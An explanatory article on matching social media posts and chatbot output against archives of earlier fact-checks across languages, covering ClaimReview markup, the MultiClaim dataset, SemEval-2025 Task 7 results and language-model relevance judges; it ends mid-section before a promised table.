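# Screening language-model misinformation against databases of already debunked claims, across languages

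## How text is matched to earlier fact-checks

Claim retrieval is the task of searching an archive of claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged for ones that match a new text. The new text, or query, is typically a social media post or a sentence from a political speech. If there is a match, nobody has to research the claim again, because a verdict and an article explaining it already exist. Researchers also call the task claim matching or previously fact-checked claim detection. Most of the early work was in English. Cross-lingual claim retrieval came later and can match a post in Hindi to a fact-check in English.

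Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make false statements, and some of these repeat claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, or found false or misleading in a published article. Claim retrieval could therefore also be used in a screen, a system that compares a model's text with the archive of fact-checks and flags or blocks the text if it repeats a debunked claim. A screen can miss a false claim because no fact-check of it exists, or because the system fails to find or apply the one that does. People often confuse these failures, but fixing the first requires more fact-checking, while fixing the second requires better software.

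### What a fact-check record holds

Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026. Fact-checkers write articles for people to read, and a program has trouble telling from the prose which claim is under review and what the verdict is. The ClaimReview markup format avoids this problem. The publisher adds a short block of code to the article's web page that lists the claim, the verdict and a few other facts under fixed names. A small group that included Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post developed the idea in 2015, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2025).

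A guide for publishers, Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, contains a worked example, an invented page about the claim that the world is flat:

| Field | What it holds | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | the claim, in a short summary | "The world is flat" |
| reviewRating | the verdict, in words and optionally as a number | "False"; 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
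| url | the address of the full article | the page itself |
| author | the publisher of the fact-check | an invented "science watch" |
| itemReviewed | who made the claim, when, and where it appeared | the "Square World Society", 20 June 2024 |

Google requires the claim, the rating and the web address, and recommends the other fields. It advises publishers to keep the claim under 75 characters, so a search system usually compares text against one short sentence. Ratings are less uniform, since each organisation has its own scale and the middle grades differ in subtle ways.

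The fields in Google's guide do not include the language of the claim. Researchers who build multilingual archives add it themselves with language-detection software. For *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, a public competition in claim retrieval, Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) prepared records of earlier fact-checks. Each record holds the claim, the article's title, an English machine translation of both, the detected language, a link and a time stamp. The time stamp matters because an old verdict can mislead. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* that a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week.

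ClaimReview also lets a publisher record where a claim has appeared. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), a post about work at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, recommends wider use of a separate "Claim" entry, which describes a statement by some author that appears in one or more places. If publishers filled this in consistently, repeats of the same false claim would already be linked. Even partial use of such fields has helped researchers, because when a fact-check lists the posts it reviewed, they can use each post as a query and the fact-check as its correct answer.

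Publishers have tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks this way, according to Poynter. Google Search used to show the tagged claim and verdict next to its results, but in June 2025 Google (2025) announced the end of that display. According to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), this leaves readers with generic results that omit the conclusion. Google's announcement did not affect uses of the tags outside Search, and software can still query the collection through Google's *Fact Check Tools API*. In August 2026, the schema.org page for the property *claimReviewed* listed it as used on between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains.

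### Where the task came from

Before matching claims to earlier fact-checks had a name, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) suggested it in *Fact Checking* as one way for a computer to judge a politician's statement. The computer would find the most similar statements that journalists had already checked and return the same label. They noted that this method can catch repetitions and paraphrases of false claims, but not new ones.

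Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020), in *That is a Known Lie*, defined matching claims to earlier fact-checks as a research task and provided data for it. Given an input claim, a system must rank a set of fact-checked claims so that all those that help verify the input, or part of it, come before those that do not. The purpose was to save labour, because checking a claim by hand can take hours, viral claims return after a while, and politicians repeat themselves (Donald Trump had repeated one claim over 80 times). The team also imagined a journalist confronting a politician with an earlier fact-check during a live interview.

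Retrieval also appealed because it leaves the verdict to a human. Nakov and colleagues describe interviews that Full Fact held with fact-checkers from 24 organisations. Most did not expect, in the foreseeable future, to use software that judges claims, but they wanted help finding claims, including ones somebody had already checked. In the workflow that Nakov and colleagues lay out, the archive search comes after choosing a claim worth checking and before looking for evidence.

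Shaar and colleagues built two collections. For political speech they used PolitiFact, an American site that publishes round-ups after major debates and links some of the statements to its own earlier fact-checks. Round-ups of 78 events from 2012 to 2019 gave 768 pairs of a statement and a checked claim, and a system has to find the matching claim among 16,636. For social media they used Snopes, a site about rumours and urban legends, and paired 1,000 tweets with the articles that discussed them. Here the system searches 10,396 claims.

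Some claims are easy to match to a fact-check because the wording is identical. Others share almost no words with the fact-check. For example, the debate line "Hillary wants to give amnesty" matches a fact-check of the claim that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders". In a sample of 100 PolitiFact pairs, researchers judged 48 too different to match by simple text comparison.

That example also shows how loose the word "match" is, since wanting an amnesty and wanting open borders are different positions. Shaar and colleagues did not try to define a match formally and relied on the links that fact-checkers had made. Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, offered a practical definition in which two messages match if one fact-check can serve both. They worked with WhatsApp messages in English and four Indian languages. Two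 versions of a warning about barbers' towels and coronavirus counted as very similar, although the details differed. A rumour of a curfew in Mumbai and one of a military lockdown in Mumbai and Pune were only somewhat similar, so one article would answer them only in part. Two messages about fake pictures, one of Narendra Modi and one of the cricketer Virat Kohli, did not match at all, although their wording was nearly the same.

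### From a post to a match, step by step

Suppose a typical system receives this German post: "Die Ärzte verschweigen es euch: jeden Morgen ein Glas Zwiebelwasser, und die Gicht ist weg! Bitte teilen." (The doctors are hiding it from you: a glass of onion water every morning, and the gout is gone! Please share.) Its archive contains an English record, "Drinking the water from boiled onions cures gout", with the verdict False.

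The system first reduces the post to the claim it makes, here "Zwiebelwasser heilt Gicht" (onion water cures gout). Researchers call this step claim normalisation, though some systems skip it and search with the raw post. It is difficult partly because many messages assert nothing checkable. Annotators working for Kazemi and colleagues found a claim in 69% of the Malayalam messages they examined but only 21% of the Tamil ones, and they agreed less about whether a message contained a claim than about whether two claims were similar. Other messages only imply their claim. One German post in the competition data of Peng and colleagues argues that a low election turnout would make the "occupier statute" invalid. The matching fact-check addresses the claim that Germany is an occupied country, which the post implies but does not state.

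**Embedding it.** An embedding model turns the claim into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts of similar meaning get similar vectors. The system has done the same for every record in the archive beforehand. For the German sentence to land near the English one, the model needs training on translations. Kazemi and colleagues used a method with two models, a good existing "teacher" and a multilingual "student". For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$, training adjusts the student $M_S$ to make this quantity small, averaged over many pairs:

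$$\big(M_T(s)-M_S(s)\big)^2+\big(M_T(s)-M_S(t)\big)^2$$

Here $M_T(s)$ is the teacher's vector for the original sentence. The first term pulls the student's vector for the original towards it, and the second does the same for the translation, so the student's two vectors end up close together. A simpler method is to machine-translate everything into English and use an English embedding model.

**Comparing.** The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

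$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products; the denominator multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for arithmetic. Let the German claim be $q=(2,1,2)$, which has length 3, and let the archive hold three records, also of length 3:

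- "Onion water prevents colds", $(2,2,1)$: similarity $8/9\approx0.89$
- "Drinking the water from boiled onions cures gout", $(2,-1,2)$: similarity $7/9\approx0.78$
- "The finance minister paid no tax", $(1,2,-2)$: similarity $0$

The system ranks the archived records by these values and keeps the top few. In this case, the right record comes second, behind one about the same remedy but a different illness.

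An older method, BM25, scores records by the words they share with the query. Within one language, it takes little compute and often performs well. Across languages, there are almost no shared words to score. "Zwiebelwasser heilt Gicht", for example, has no word in common with the English record. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) introduced cross-lingual retrieval as a task of its own, and included BM25 on untranslated text in that part of its tests only for completeness.

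A slower and more accurate model, the reranker, then reorders the first candidates. It can compare each one closely with the query because there are only a few dozen. In the example, it should distinguish colds from gout and move the right record to the top. The reranker of Shaar and colleagues combined BM25 scores with embedding similarities. On the 154 test pairs from PolitiFact, BM25 alone put a correct fact-check first for 49% of the queries, the best embedding method alone for 46%, and the combination for 54%.

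The search only ranks the stored fact-checks, so one always comes first, even if it is a poor match. The system then needs a way to decide whether a fact-check really applies to the claim. This can be a person, a cut-off on the similarity score, or another model that reads both texts and answers yes or no. *Claim2Vec* (2026), a study of embeddings for grouping claims, reserves the term "claim matching" for this decision about a pair and calls the database search "fact-checked claim retrieval". Many papers ignore this distinction, but it is useful because a system can be good at one task and bad at the other.

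### How researchers score a search

The commonest score is Success@k, the share of queries for which at least one correct fact-check is among the first k results. For $N$ queries,

$$\text{Success@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\text{a correct fact-check is in the top }k\text{ for query }i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Shaar and colleagues call the same thing HasPositive@k. It makes no difference to this score whether the correct record is in first place or in place k.

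Mean average precision (MAP) does reward a better order. For each correct record, take the share of correct results from the top of the list down to that record. The average of these shares is the query's average precision, and MAP is the mean over all queries. An invented set of three queries:

| Query | Places of the correct fact-checks | Success@1 | Success@10 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
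| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 |
| **Mean** | | **0.33** | **0.67** | **0.53** |

Definitions vary a little between papers. Pikuliak and colleagues count pairs of a post and a fact-check rather than individual posts. The example has four such pairs, and the fact-check is in the top ten for three of them, so Success@10 by their definition would be 0.75 for the same lists.

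### When the text comes from a language model

Researchers developed these methods for human users. Shaar and colleagues chose small values of k because a journalist can skim three to five results and pick out the true match. A screen that runs on every chatbot answer has no such reader, so it can use a match below the first result only if software can pick it out. Those lower results add many matches. The reranker that put a correct fact-check first for 54% of the PolitiFact queries had one in the top five for 69% and in the top twenty for 79%.

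Most of what people ask chatbots for, such as recipes, computer code and letters, has no counterpart in any fact-check archive, so a matching system should return nothing for nearly every query. Success@k does not measure whether a system can do this. In the competition data of Peng and colleagues, every post has at least one known fact-check, so a system is not penalised for always returning ten records. Matches were also rare when Kazemi and colleagues collected pairs for annotation. Random pairs would hardly ever have matched, so they favoured pairs with fairly high similarity scores. Even then, annotators rated only 6% to 21% of the pairs as very similar, depending on the language.

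The correct pairs in the benchmarks may also be easier to match than those found in actual screening. Pikuliak and colleagues warn that a fact-checker may have written the article about the same post used as the query. If so, the two are likely to share names and phrases. The article was not written about a model's answer, so any resemblance between them must come from the claim itself.

Length is also a problem, because an archived claim is usually one sentence, while a chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a collection of model-written misinformation for testing detection systems, includes examples of such long texts. One of its prompts is for an article of 200 to 400 words with at least three or four specific factual claims. Another has the model take a real article and make one key fact false while leaving everything else accurate. A single vector for such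 a text would mostly reflect the accurate part. The obvious remedy is to split the text into claims and search for each separately. Shaar and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale in a debate sentence about Trump and Libya, which contained two claims and needed two fact-checks. However, every extra search gives the system another chance to flag a text that does not assert a debunked claim.

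For a screen to catch a false claim in a model's text, then, a fact-check has to exist, the system has to pick the claim out of the text, the search has to find the fact-check, and the final judgement has to be that it applies. This gives a simple product:

**share of false claims caught = coverage × extraction × retrieval × correct decision**

Coverage is the share of false claims for which the archive holds an applicable fact-check. Extraction is the share of those claims that the system isolates in usable form. Retrieval is the share of the isolated claims whose fact-check appears among the results passed on for judgement, and the last factor is the share of these that the system correctly flags. With invented values of 0.4, 0.9, 0.86 and 0.8, the product is

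$$0.4\times0.9\times0.86\times0.8\approx0.25$$

so the screen would catch about a quarter of the false claims, although each of its three technical steps succeeds at least 80% of the time.

Multiplying figures from separate studies makes the simplifying assumption that the factors are independent. A claim in odd wording is probably hard to extract, find and judge. If the same claims tend to fail at several steps, the true share is somewhat higher than the product. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a screen that flagged everything would score very well. It does show which improvements would help most. In the invented example, perfect retrieval would raise the share only from 0.25 to 0.29, and even a system that made no mistakes would reach only 0.4, because the other 60% of false claims have no fact-check.

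## Benchmark results for retrieval within and across languages

In a 2025 retrieval competition, the best system placed a correct fact-check among its first ten results for 96.0% of posts when post and fact-check shared a language, and for 85.9% when their languages could differ. BM25, the word-matching method, reached 81.2% and 60.3%. These figures cover only posts with a known matching fact-check, and they depend a good deal on how the test data was created.

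### How MultiClaim links posts to fact-checks

The competition grew out of MultiClaim, a collection that Pikuliak and colleagues published in 2023. It holds 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages from 142 organisations, and 28,092 posts in 27 languages from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Most of the fact-checks came from Google's Fact Check Explorer, and the team added major sources missing from it, such as Snopes.

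The team paired posts with fact-checks using two signals left by fact-checkers. Some fact-checks link to the posts they review in their ClaimReview fields, and the team used those links directly. Other articles only mention a Facebook or Instagram post in the text, which is weak evidence of a match, so the team paired these posts only if the platform displayed a warning on them, using the fact-check that the warning linked to. This produced 31,305 pairs, including 26,774 within one language and 4,212 across languages. The team also extracted text from attached images and machine-translated everything into English, so researchers can run the same method on originals and translations.

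In the first tests, the best English embedding model, applied to the translations, reached a Success@10 of 0.83 within a language and 0.56 across languages. The best scores of multilingual models on the original texts were lower, at 0.70 and 0.22. Among the English models, size had almost no relation to performance.

### The SemEval-2025 competition

SemEval is a recurring series of competitions in which organisers release language data and teams submit systems. Peng and colleagues ran Task 7 of the 2025 edition with two tracks. In the monolingual track, systems searched only the fact-checks written in the language of the post. In the cross-lingual track, they searched the full set, which contained 272,447 claims in the final test.

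Training and development data came from MultiClaim. For the final test, the organisers collected newer posts, published up to March 2024, and added two unannounced languages, Polish and Turkish. The monolingual test had 4,276 posts and the cross-lingual test had 4,000. The monolingual score is the unweighted average of the scores for ten languages, so the 93 Malay posts count as much as the 500 English ones.

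The organisers ran four baselines. One was BM25, which gives more weight to a rare shared word such as "gout" than to a common one such as "water", and adds less for each repetition of a word. It searched the English translations. On untranslated text, Pikuliak and colleagues had measured BM25's cross-lingual score at 0.06. The other three were embedding models not trained for the task.

Of the 31 teams that submitted results, 23 described their systems in a paper. The table gives Success@10 for the two leaders, the five highest-ranked monolingual systems with a paper, and the baselines.

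| System | Text it searches with | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI | no paper | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| PALI | no paper | 0.947 | 0.827 |
| TIFIN India | English translations | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| RACAI | original languages | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| QUST_NLP | both; translations only across languages | 0.937 | 0.793 |
| UniBuc-AE | both | 0.934 | 0.790 |
| UWBa | English translations | 0.927 | 0.783 |
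| *Baseline:* E5-Large | original languages | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| *Baseline:* BM25 | English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| *Baseline:* GTR-T5-Large | English translations | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| *Baseline:* Paraphrase-Multi-v2 | original languages | 0.568 | 0.411 |

PINGAN AI and PALI took the first two places in both tracks, but neither has a paper describing its system, so the reason for their lead is unknown. The documented systems below them scored close together, at least in the monolingual track. BM25 beat seven of the 27 teams in the monolingual track and eight of the 28 in the cross-lingual track.

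### Translation or a multilingual model

TIFIN India and RACAI, the two best documented systems, solved the language problem in opposite ways and came out almost level.

*TIFIN India at SemEval-2025* (Devadiga, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates everything into English. It uses Stella, an English embedding model small enough for a home computer's graphics card, which the team improved in steps. On the monolingual test set, Stella alone scored 0.816. Adding an instruction before each query raised the score to 0.831. Using the team's own translations of the posts, made with the language model Aya Expanse 8B, raised it to 0.884, and training Stella on the translated posts raised it to 0.922. Reranking and merging result lists added another 0.016. Translating the test posts took 61 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and training took 35 minutes.

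Chivereanu and Tufis (2025), in *RACAI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, left every text in its original language. They used BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, a much larger multilingual model with nine billion parameters, and trained only about 54 million added weights. Their system has a single search step and no reranker, and it was slightly better than TIFIN India's at retrieval across languages.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two approaches is now negligible, unlike in 2023. That holds for the top-ranked trained systems, but translation still helped off-the-shelf models across languages. In *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues (2025) ran the multilingual model BGE-M3 on the original and translated development data. The originals gave slightly better results within a language (0.808 against 0.794), but the translations were clearly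 better across languages (0.495 against 0.409).

Combining the original text with its translation does not always improve retrieval. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, found that for one of their best models, the combination beat either version alone when post and claim were in the same language. Across languages, a smaller model did worse with the combination, scoring 0.469, compared with 0.585 on translations alone and 0.529 on originals alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra text acts as noise in the cross-language setting.

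Translation can also remove information. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example of "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18", which in English could refer to any country. The original claim is in Bengali, which suggests Bangladesh. A screen that translates claims before searching should therefore record the original language.

### Training on near misses

Three of the five best documented monolingual systems improved their embedding models by contrastive training. The model sees a batch of posts, each with its correct fact-check, and learns to place each post closer to its own fact-check than to the others in the batch. Chivereanu and Tufis minimise this quantity for a batch of $N$ pairs:

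$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(p_i,f_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(p_i,f_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of post $i$, $f_i$ is the vector of its fact-check, and sim is the cosine similarity. The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the right fact-check is far more similar to the post than any other is.

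Most wrong fact-checks in a random batch concern some unrelated topic, and the model learns little from them. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and a batch has one correct fact-check, with similarity 0.8, and one wrong one. If the wrong one has similarity 0.1, the loss is about 0.001, which leaves almost nothing to correct. If it has similarity 0.7, the loss is about 0.31. Researchers call such near misses hard negatives. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) gives an example in which a post and a claim both mention abortion and "9 months", but one concerns a measure proposed in California and the other a measure in Ohio.

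Pikuliak and colleagues had already concluded that random negatives were too easy, because their models fitted the training data almost perfectly after a few passes. Devadiga and colleagues got marginal gains from training on correct pairs alone and substantial gains after adding hard negatives. They tried 5 to 80 hard negatives per post, saw little improvement beyond 40, and settled on 20 to save computing time. The gain is largest across languages. In *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, multilingual-e5-large scored 0.632 on cross-lingual pairs without further training, 0.658 after training with random negatives, and 0.708 after training with hard negatives.

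### Reranking and voting

Rerankers had mixed results. Devadiga and colleagues tried four off-the-shelf rerankers on Stella's results, and all of them lowered Success@10, by between 0.07 and 0.13. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model with 72 billion parameters, raised it by 0.025 when told to order the top 50 candidates. Liu and colleagues tested a reranker called v2-m3 on the monolingual development data. It scored 0.728 off the shelf, below the 0.879 of their best retrieval model alone, and 0.926 after training on posts and fact-checks.

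Several systems pooled the results of different models as a last step. Enache (2025), in *UniBuc-AE at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, searched for the voting weights that gave the best result on the development data. Liu and colleagues combined the votes of six rerankers, giving more weight to those that had done well before. In the cross-lingual track, this raised the development score from 0.803 for the best single reranker to 0.841.

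Simpler designs were not far behind. Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025), in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, came seventh and ninth without training any models. They embedded the English translations with existing models and merged the top results for some languages. Devadiga and colleagues recommend leaving out the language-model reranker, because translation and a trained embedding model provide most of the benefit. This advice is useful for a screen that has to check a large volume of text, though a reranker may matter more where only the first result counts.

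### Small pools and new languages

The monolingual average combines scores from claim sets of very different sizes. The table shows the winner's and BM25's scores, ordered by the number of claims searched.

| Language | Claims in the pool | PINGAN AI | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 583 | 0.995 | 0.907 |
| Malay | 686 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| French | 6,316 | 0.972 | 0.822 |
| German | 7,485 | 0.958 | 0.812 |
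| Polish (unannounced) | 8,796 | 0.926 | 0.732 |
| Turkish (unannounced) | 12,536 | 0.948 | 0.790 |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 0.986 | 0.846 |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 0.974 | 0.796 |
| Portuguese | 32,598 | 0.926 | 0.754 |
| English | 145,287 | 0.916 | 0.750 |

Nearly all the top systems have close to perfect scores on Thai and Malay, and even BM25 exceeds 0.9. With fewer than 700 claims to choose from, there are few plausible wrong answers to fill the first ten places. The two languages raise the overall average only slightly. Without them, the winning system's average falls from 0.960 to 0.951, and BM25's from 0.812 to 0.788. The high scores do not show that claim retrieval is solved for Thai and Malay, and the Thai score would probably fall if Thai fact-checkers published as much as English-language ones.

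Pool size cannot be the whole explanation, since Arabic and Spanish have larger pools than Polish and much better scores. There is little evidence that the weaker results in Polish and Turkish come from a lack of training data, the explanation given by Peng and colleagues, who call generalisation to unseen languages a big challenge. The winner scored the same in Polish as in Portuguese, lower in English and higher in Turkish. BM25, which needs no training examples, scored lowest in Polish, followed by English and Portuguese. Something about the posts or labels in these languages seems to make them difficult for any method. Liu and colleagues translated training posts into Polish to make up for the missing data, but the rerankers trained on them scored 0.832 and 0.854, below the 0.886 of a larger reranker without Polish training.

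The drop in scores from the development data to the final test is more worrying. The cross-lingual score of Chivereanu and Tufis fell from 0.927 to 0.825, and that of Liu and colleagues from 0.841 to 0.793. The untrained system of Lenc and colleagues did not drop (0.775 and 0.783), which suggests that the newer posts were no harder in themselves. The development posts were a random sample of the same collection as the training posts, and many probably repeated rumours from the training data. The trained systems still scored higher than the untrained one on the new posts, but by much less than on the development posts. A screening system normally has to handle new rumours, so the test scores are the better guide to how well it would work.

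### What the cross-lingual score contains

More than a third of the pairs in the cross-lingual test match a post to a fact-check in the same language (1,923 of 5,322, adding up the language combinations that Peng and colleagues list). The organisers included these pairs so that teams could not gain by ignoring every fact-check in the post's language. Of the other 3,399 pairs, 2,337 match a Hindi post to an English fact-check, and only 90 do not involve English.

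The score of 0.859 is therefore mainly an average of Hindi-to-English retrieval and same-language retrieval in a larger pool. If the winner found same-language claims as often as it did in the monolingual track, and the posts divide in the same proportions as the pairs, its rate for pairs in different languages would be about 0.80. Even that rate would be very weak evidence of how well a system would match a Polish text to a Turkish fact-check.

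The pattern reflects where the links come from. Fact-checkers in South and East Asia often write in English about posts in other languages, and their links end up in the data. A German article about a rumour rarely links to a Portuguese post with the same rumour, though rumours commonly appear in more than one language. *MultiClaimNet* (2025), a dataset of claims grouped by meaning, includes about 31,000 groups built from MultiClaim, and almost half of these contain claims in more than one language.

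### Missing pictures and missing labels

Pikuliak and colleagues examined 100 random pairs from MultiClaim by hand and found 13 posts that did not state the claim in words, so a reader needed the picture or video to see the connection. Peng and colleagues put the share at roughly 15%. If the newer test posts are similar, the winner's 96% is higher than the share of posts that express the claim in text. Systems can still find some of the fact-checks for posts that don't, because the post and the claim share a name or a place. Such a match is useful to a fact-checker, but a screen should treat it more cautiously, since a text that shares only names with a debunked claim has not repeated it.

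Missing labels make the scores too low. Pikuliak and colleagues ran six systems on the 87 posts whose pairs had passed their inspection, and had three people judge all 3,390 suggested pairs. At least two of the three accepted 719 pairs as correct. Only 96 of these were in the dataset, so it contained perhaps a seventh of the true matches. Nearly half of the accepted pairs, 336, were cross-lingual pairs whose fact-check was not in English, a type the dataset almost entirely lacks. Adding the new labels raised the Success@10 of GTR-T5-Large on these posts from 0.70 to 0.93.

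Stronger systems still show the effect. Chivereanu and Tufis sorted the failures of their best system on the development data. In about a quarter of them, the results contained a fact-check that fully covered the expected one but lacked a label. In another 42% to 51%, the post gave too little context for a lay reader to see the match. Only about one failure in ten was a complete miss, often because a long post made several claims and the system matched the wrong one.

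The methods Pikuliak and colleagues tested performed best on posts of around 500 characters and gradually worse on longer ones, which strengthens the case for splitting a chatbot's answer into claims.

They also tested whether fact-checks that copied wording from the post under review had inflated the scores. If copying helped, posts older than the fact-check should be easier to match than posts that appeared after it. GTR-T5-Large scored 80.02% on one group and 80.04% on the other. The test is indirect, but it makes large-scale copying an unlikely explanation for the high scores.

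The best systems are probably somewhat better at finding an applicable fact-check than their scores suggest, because some labels are missing. They are less good at ranking the results. Lenc and colleagues' best cross-lingual development score fell from 0.775 to 0.672 when they counted only the first five results instead of ten, and their models ranked the expected fact-check first for little more than a quarter of the pairs.

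### Results since the competition

*MultiClaim Dataset v2* (2025), the successor to the original dataset, has 435,000 fact-checked claims, 89,000 posts and 105,000 pairs, with material up to April 2025. The most thorough later test of retrieval on MultiClaim data is *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*. It compares 16 embedding models on untranslated texts and reports results for cross-lingual pairs separately from same-language pairs.

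The best results there were 0.861 for all pairs together and 0.801 for cross-lingual pairs. Both came from using a language model to reorder the top 30 results of an existing embedding model. Among the embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best on all pairs together, while BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, which RACAI had used, did best on cross-lingual pairs. Conventional rerankers were more useful than in the competition, at least for cross-lingual pairs, where they raised Success@10 by about five points on average. They helped little on all pairs together and made the strongest models' results slightly worse.

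These scores are not directly comparable with SemEval's. The main test pool had only about 6,100 claims, which makes the search easier, but the purely cross-lingual pairs make it harder. Still, 0.801 is close to the rough estimate of 0.80 for the different-language part of the SemEval test. The best published systems seem to find a known fact-check in another language within the top ten results about four times in five.

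Average retrieval scores can favour widely shared rumours. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2026) shows that embedding models return certain claims for a disproportionate number of posts, which inflates the scores for popular claims and leaves less common ones under-represented in the results.

Research in 2026 has mostly turned to related problems. The CheckThat! competition series included claim retrieval in earlier years, but its 2026 tasks are finding the scientific study behind a post, checking numerical claims, and generating whole fact-checking articles (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026). *AfrIFact* (2026) tests newer embedding models on African languages, but on retrieving evidence documents rather than earlier fact-checks. Models based on Qwen3 did better on health, while older E5 models did better on culture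 and news. The embedding model in *Claim2Vec* beat 14 others at grouping matching claims across languages, but its developers leave retrieval to future work.

The highest known scores on the SemEval test therefore remain PINGAN AI's from 2025, 0.960 within languages and 0.859 across them. The teams that documented their systems used language models for translation and reranking that are now several generations old. A rerun with current models would probably score higher, especially across languages, where there is more room to improve.

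## Deciding whether a retrieved fact-check applies

A screen has no reader to pick the right fact-check out of ten results, and the first result is wrong much more often than the scores for the first ten suggest. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* gives Success@k for two embedding models on 1,239 pairs from MultiClaim:

| First k results | Multilingual E5 | T5 |
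|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 63.4% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Some of the top-ranked results counted as errors are probably correct fact-checks, since MultiClaim doesn't label most of the true matches. Even so, a screen that always applied the first result would often apply the wrong fact-check, so a screen needs a way to reject candidates.

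### Setting a cut-off on similarity

The method that takes the least computation is a cut-off, where the system accepts a fact-check only if its cosine similarity to the query exceeds a fixed value. A cut-off works only if a given score, such as 0.85, means roughly the same thing for every query, whereas ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

With Multilingual E5, the first result had a similarity score between about 0.8 and 1.0, but it was the expected result for fewer than four posts in ten. Right and wrong answers therefore fall in the same narrow range. T5's scores ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, so a cut-off tuned for one model is useless for another. A cut-off also can't correct a wrong ranking. In the onion-water example, the record about colds scored 0.89 and the correct one about gout scored 0.78, so any cut-off low enough to admit the second also admits the first.

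Some fact-checks also come up repeatedly regardless of relevance, which the same study calls retrieval bias. The most common first result was a piece of JavaScript stored in the archive in place of a claim, which came first for 12 posts with an average similarity of 0.811. A bare Google Drive link (0.799) and an entry beginning "A message is being widely shared on" (0.898) came first for five posts each. A cut-off of 0.85 would remove the code and the link but keep the third entry. Cleaning the archive would be a safer way to remove the code and the link.

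The size of the bias is unclear, because a widely repeated rumour should come up often and the published counts do not separate correct retrievals from incorrect ones. The JavaScript came first in only about 1% of searches. The problem could be worse when screening chatbot answers, because most of them have no true match in the archive, so an entry that slightly resembles everything is likely to rank first.

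A language model can also check whether each candidate is relevant to the post. When the study kept the highest-ranked candidate that the model accepted, the share of correct first results rose from 38.8% to 63.1% with Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. It rose only to 42.8% with Google's Gemma3 12B. With Meta's Llama3.1 8B it barely changed, at 38.9%, as would be expected if the model accepted nearly every candidate.

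### Language models as judges

The main test of such judges is AMC-16K, which has 16,000 pairs in 20 languages, each made up of a post and a fact-checked claim. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues built it from MultiClaim for *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025). For the same-language half, they took 40 posts in each language and paired each post with the ten claims that Multilingual E5 ranked highest for it. The other half pairs posts with claims in a different language, such as Slovak posts with Czech claims, drawn from the first 100 results.

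Six annotators marked a claim as relevant if the post implied it and the fact-check could help to verify the post. Only 16% of the post-claim pairs qualified, ranging from 38.5% for English posts with English claims to 0.5% for Burmese posts with Malay claims. Each pair had only one annotator, and in a separate test the annotators' agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the answers counted as model errors are therefore on pairs that people would also disagree about.

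With so few relevant pairs, plain accuracy is misleading, because a model that always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time. Vykopal and colleagues use macro F1 instead. For one class, such as the relevant pairs, F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of pairs correctly put in the class, $FP$ the number wrongly put there, and $FN$ the number wrongly left out. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for relevant pairs and the F1 for irrelevant ones. The model that always answers "no" scores 0 on the first and about 0.91 on the second, so its macro F1 is only 0.46.

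The team tested seven open models: Mistral Large, Command R+, two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama3.1, and Mistral 7B. They tried five styles of instruction, including a task description, the same description with ten solved examples, and a request to reason step by step. The table shows results for some combinations of model and instruction. In each cell, the first figure is for pairs in the same language and the second is for pairs in different languages.

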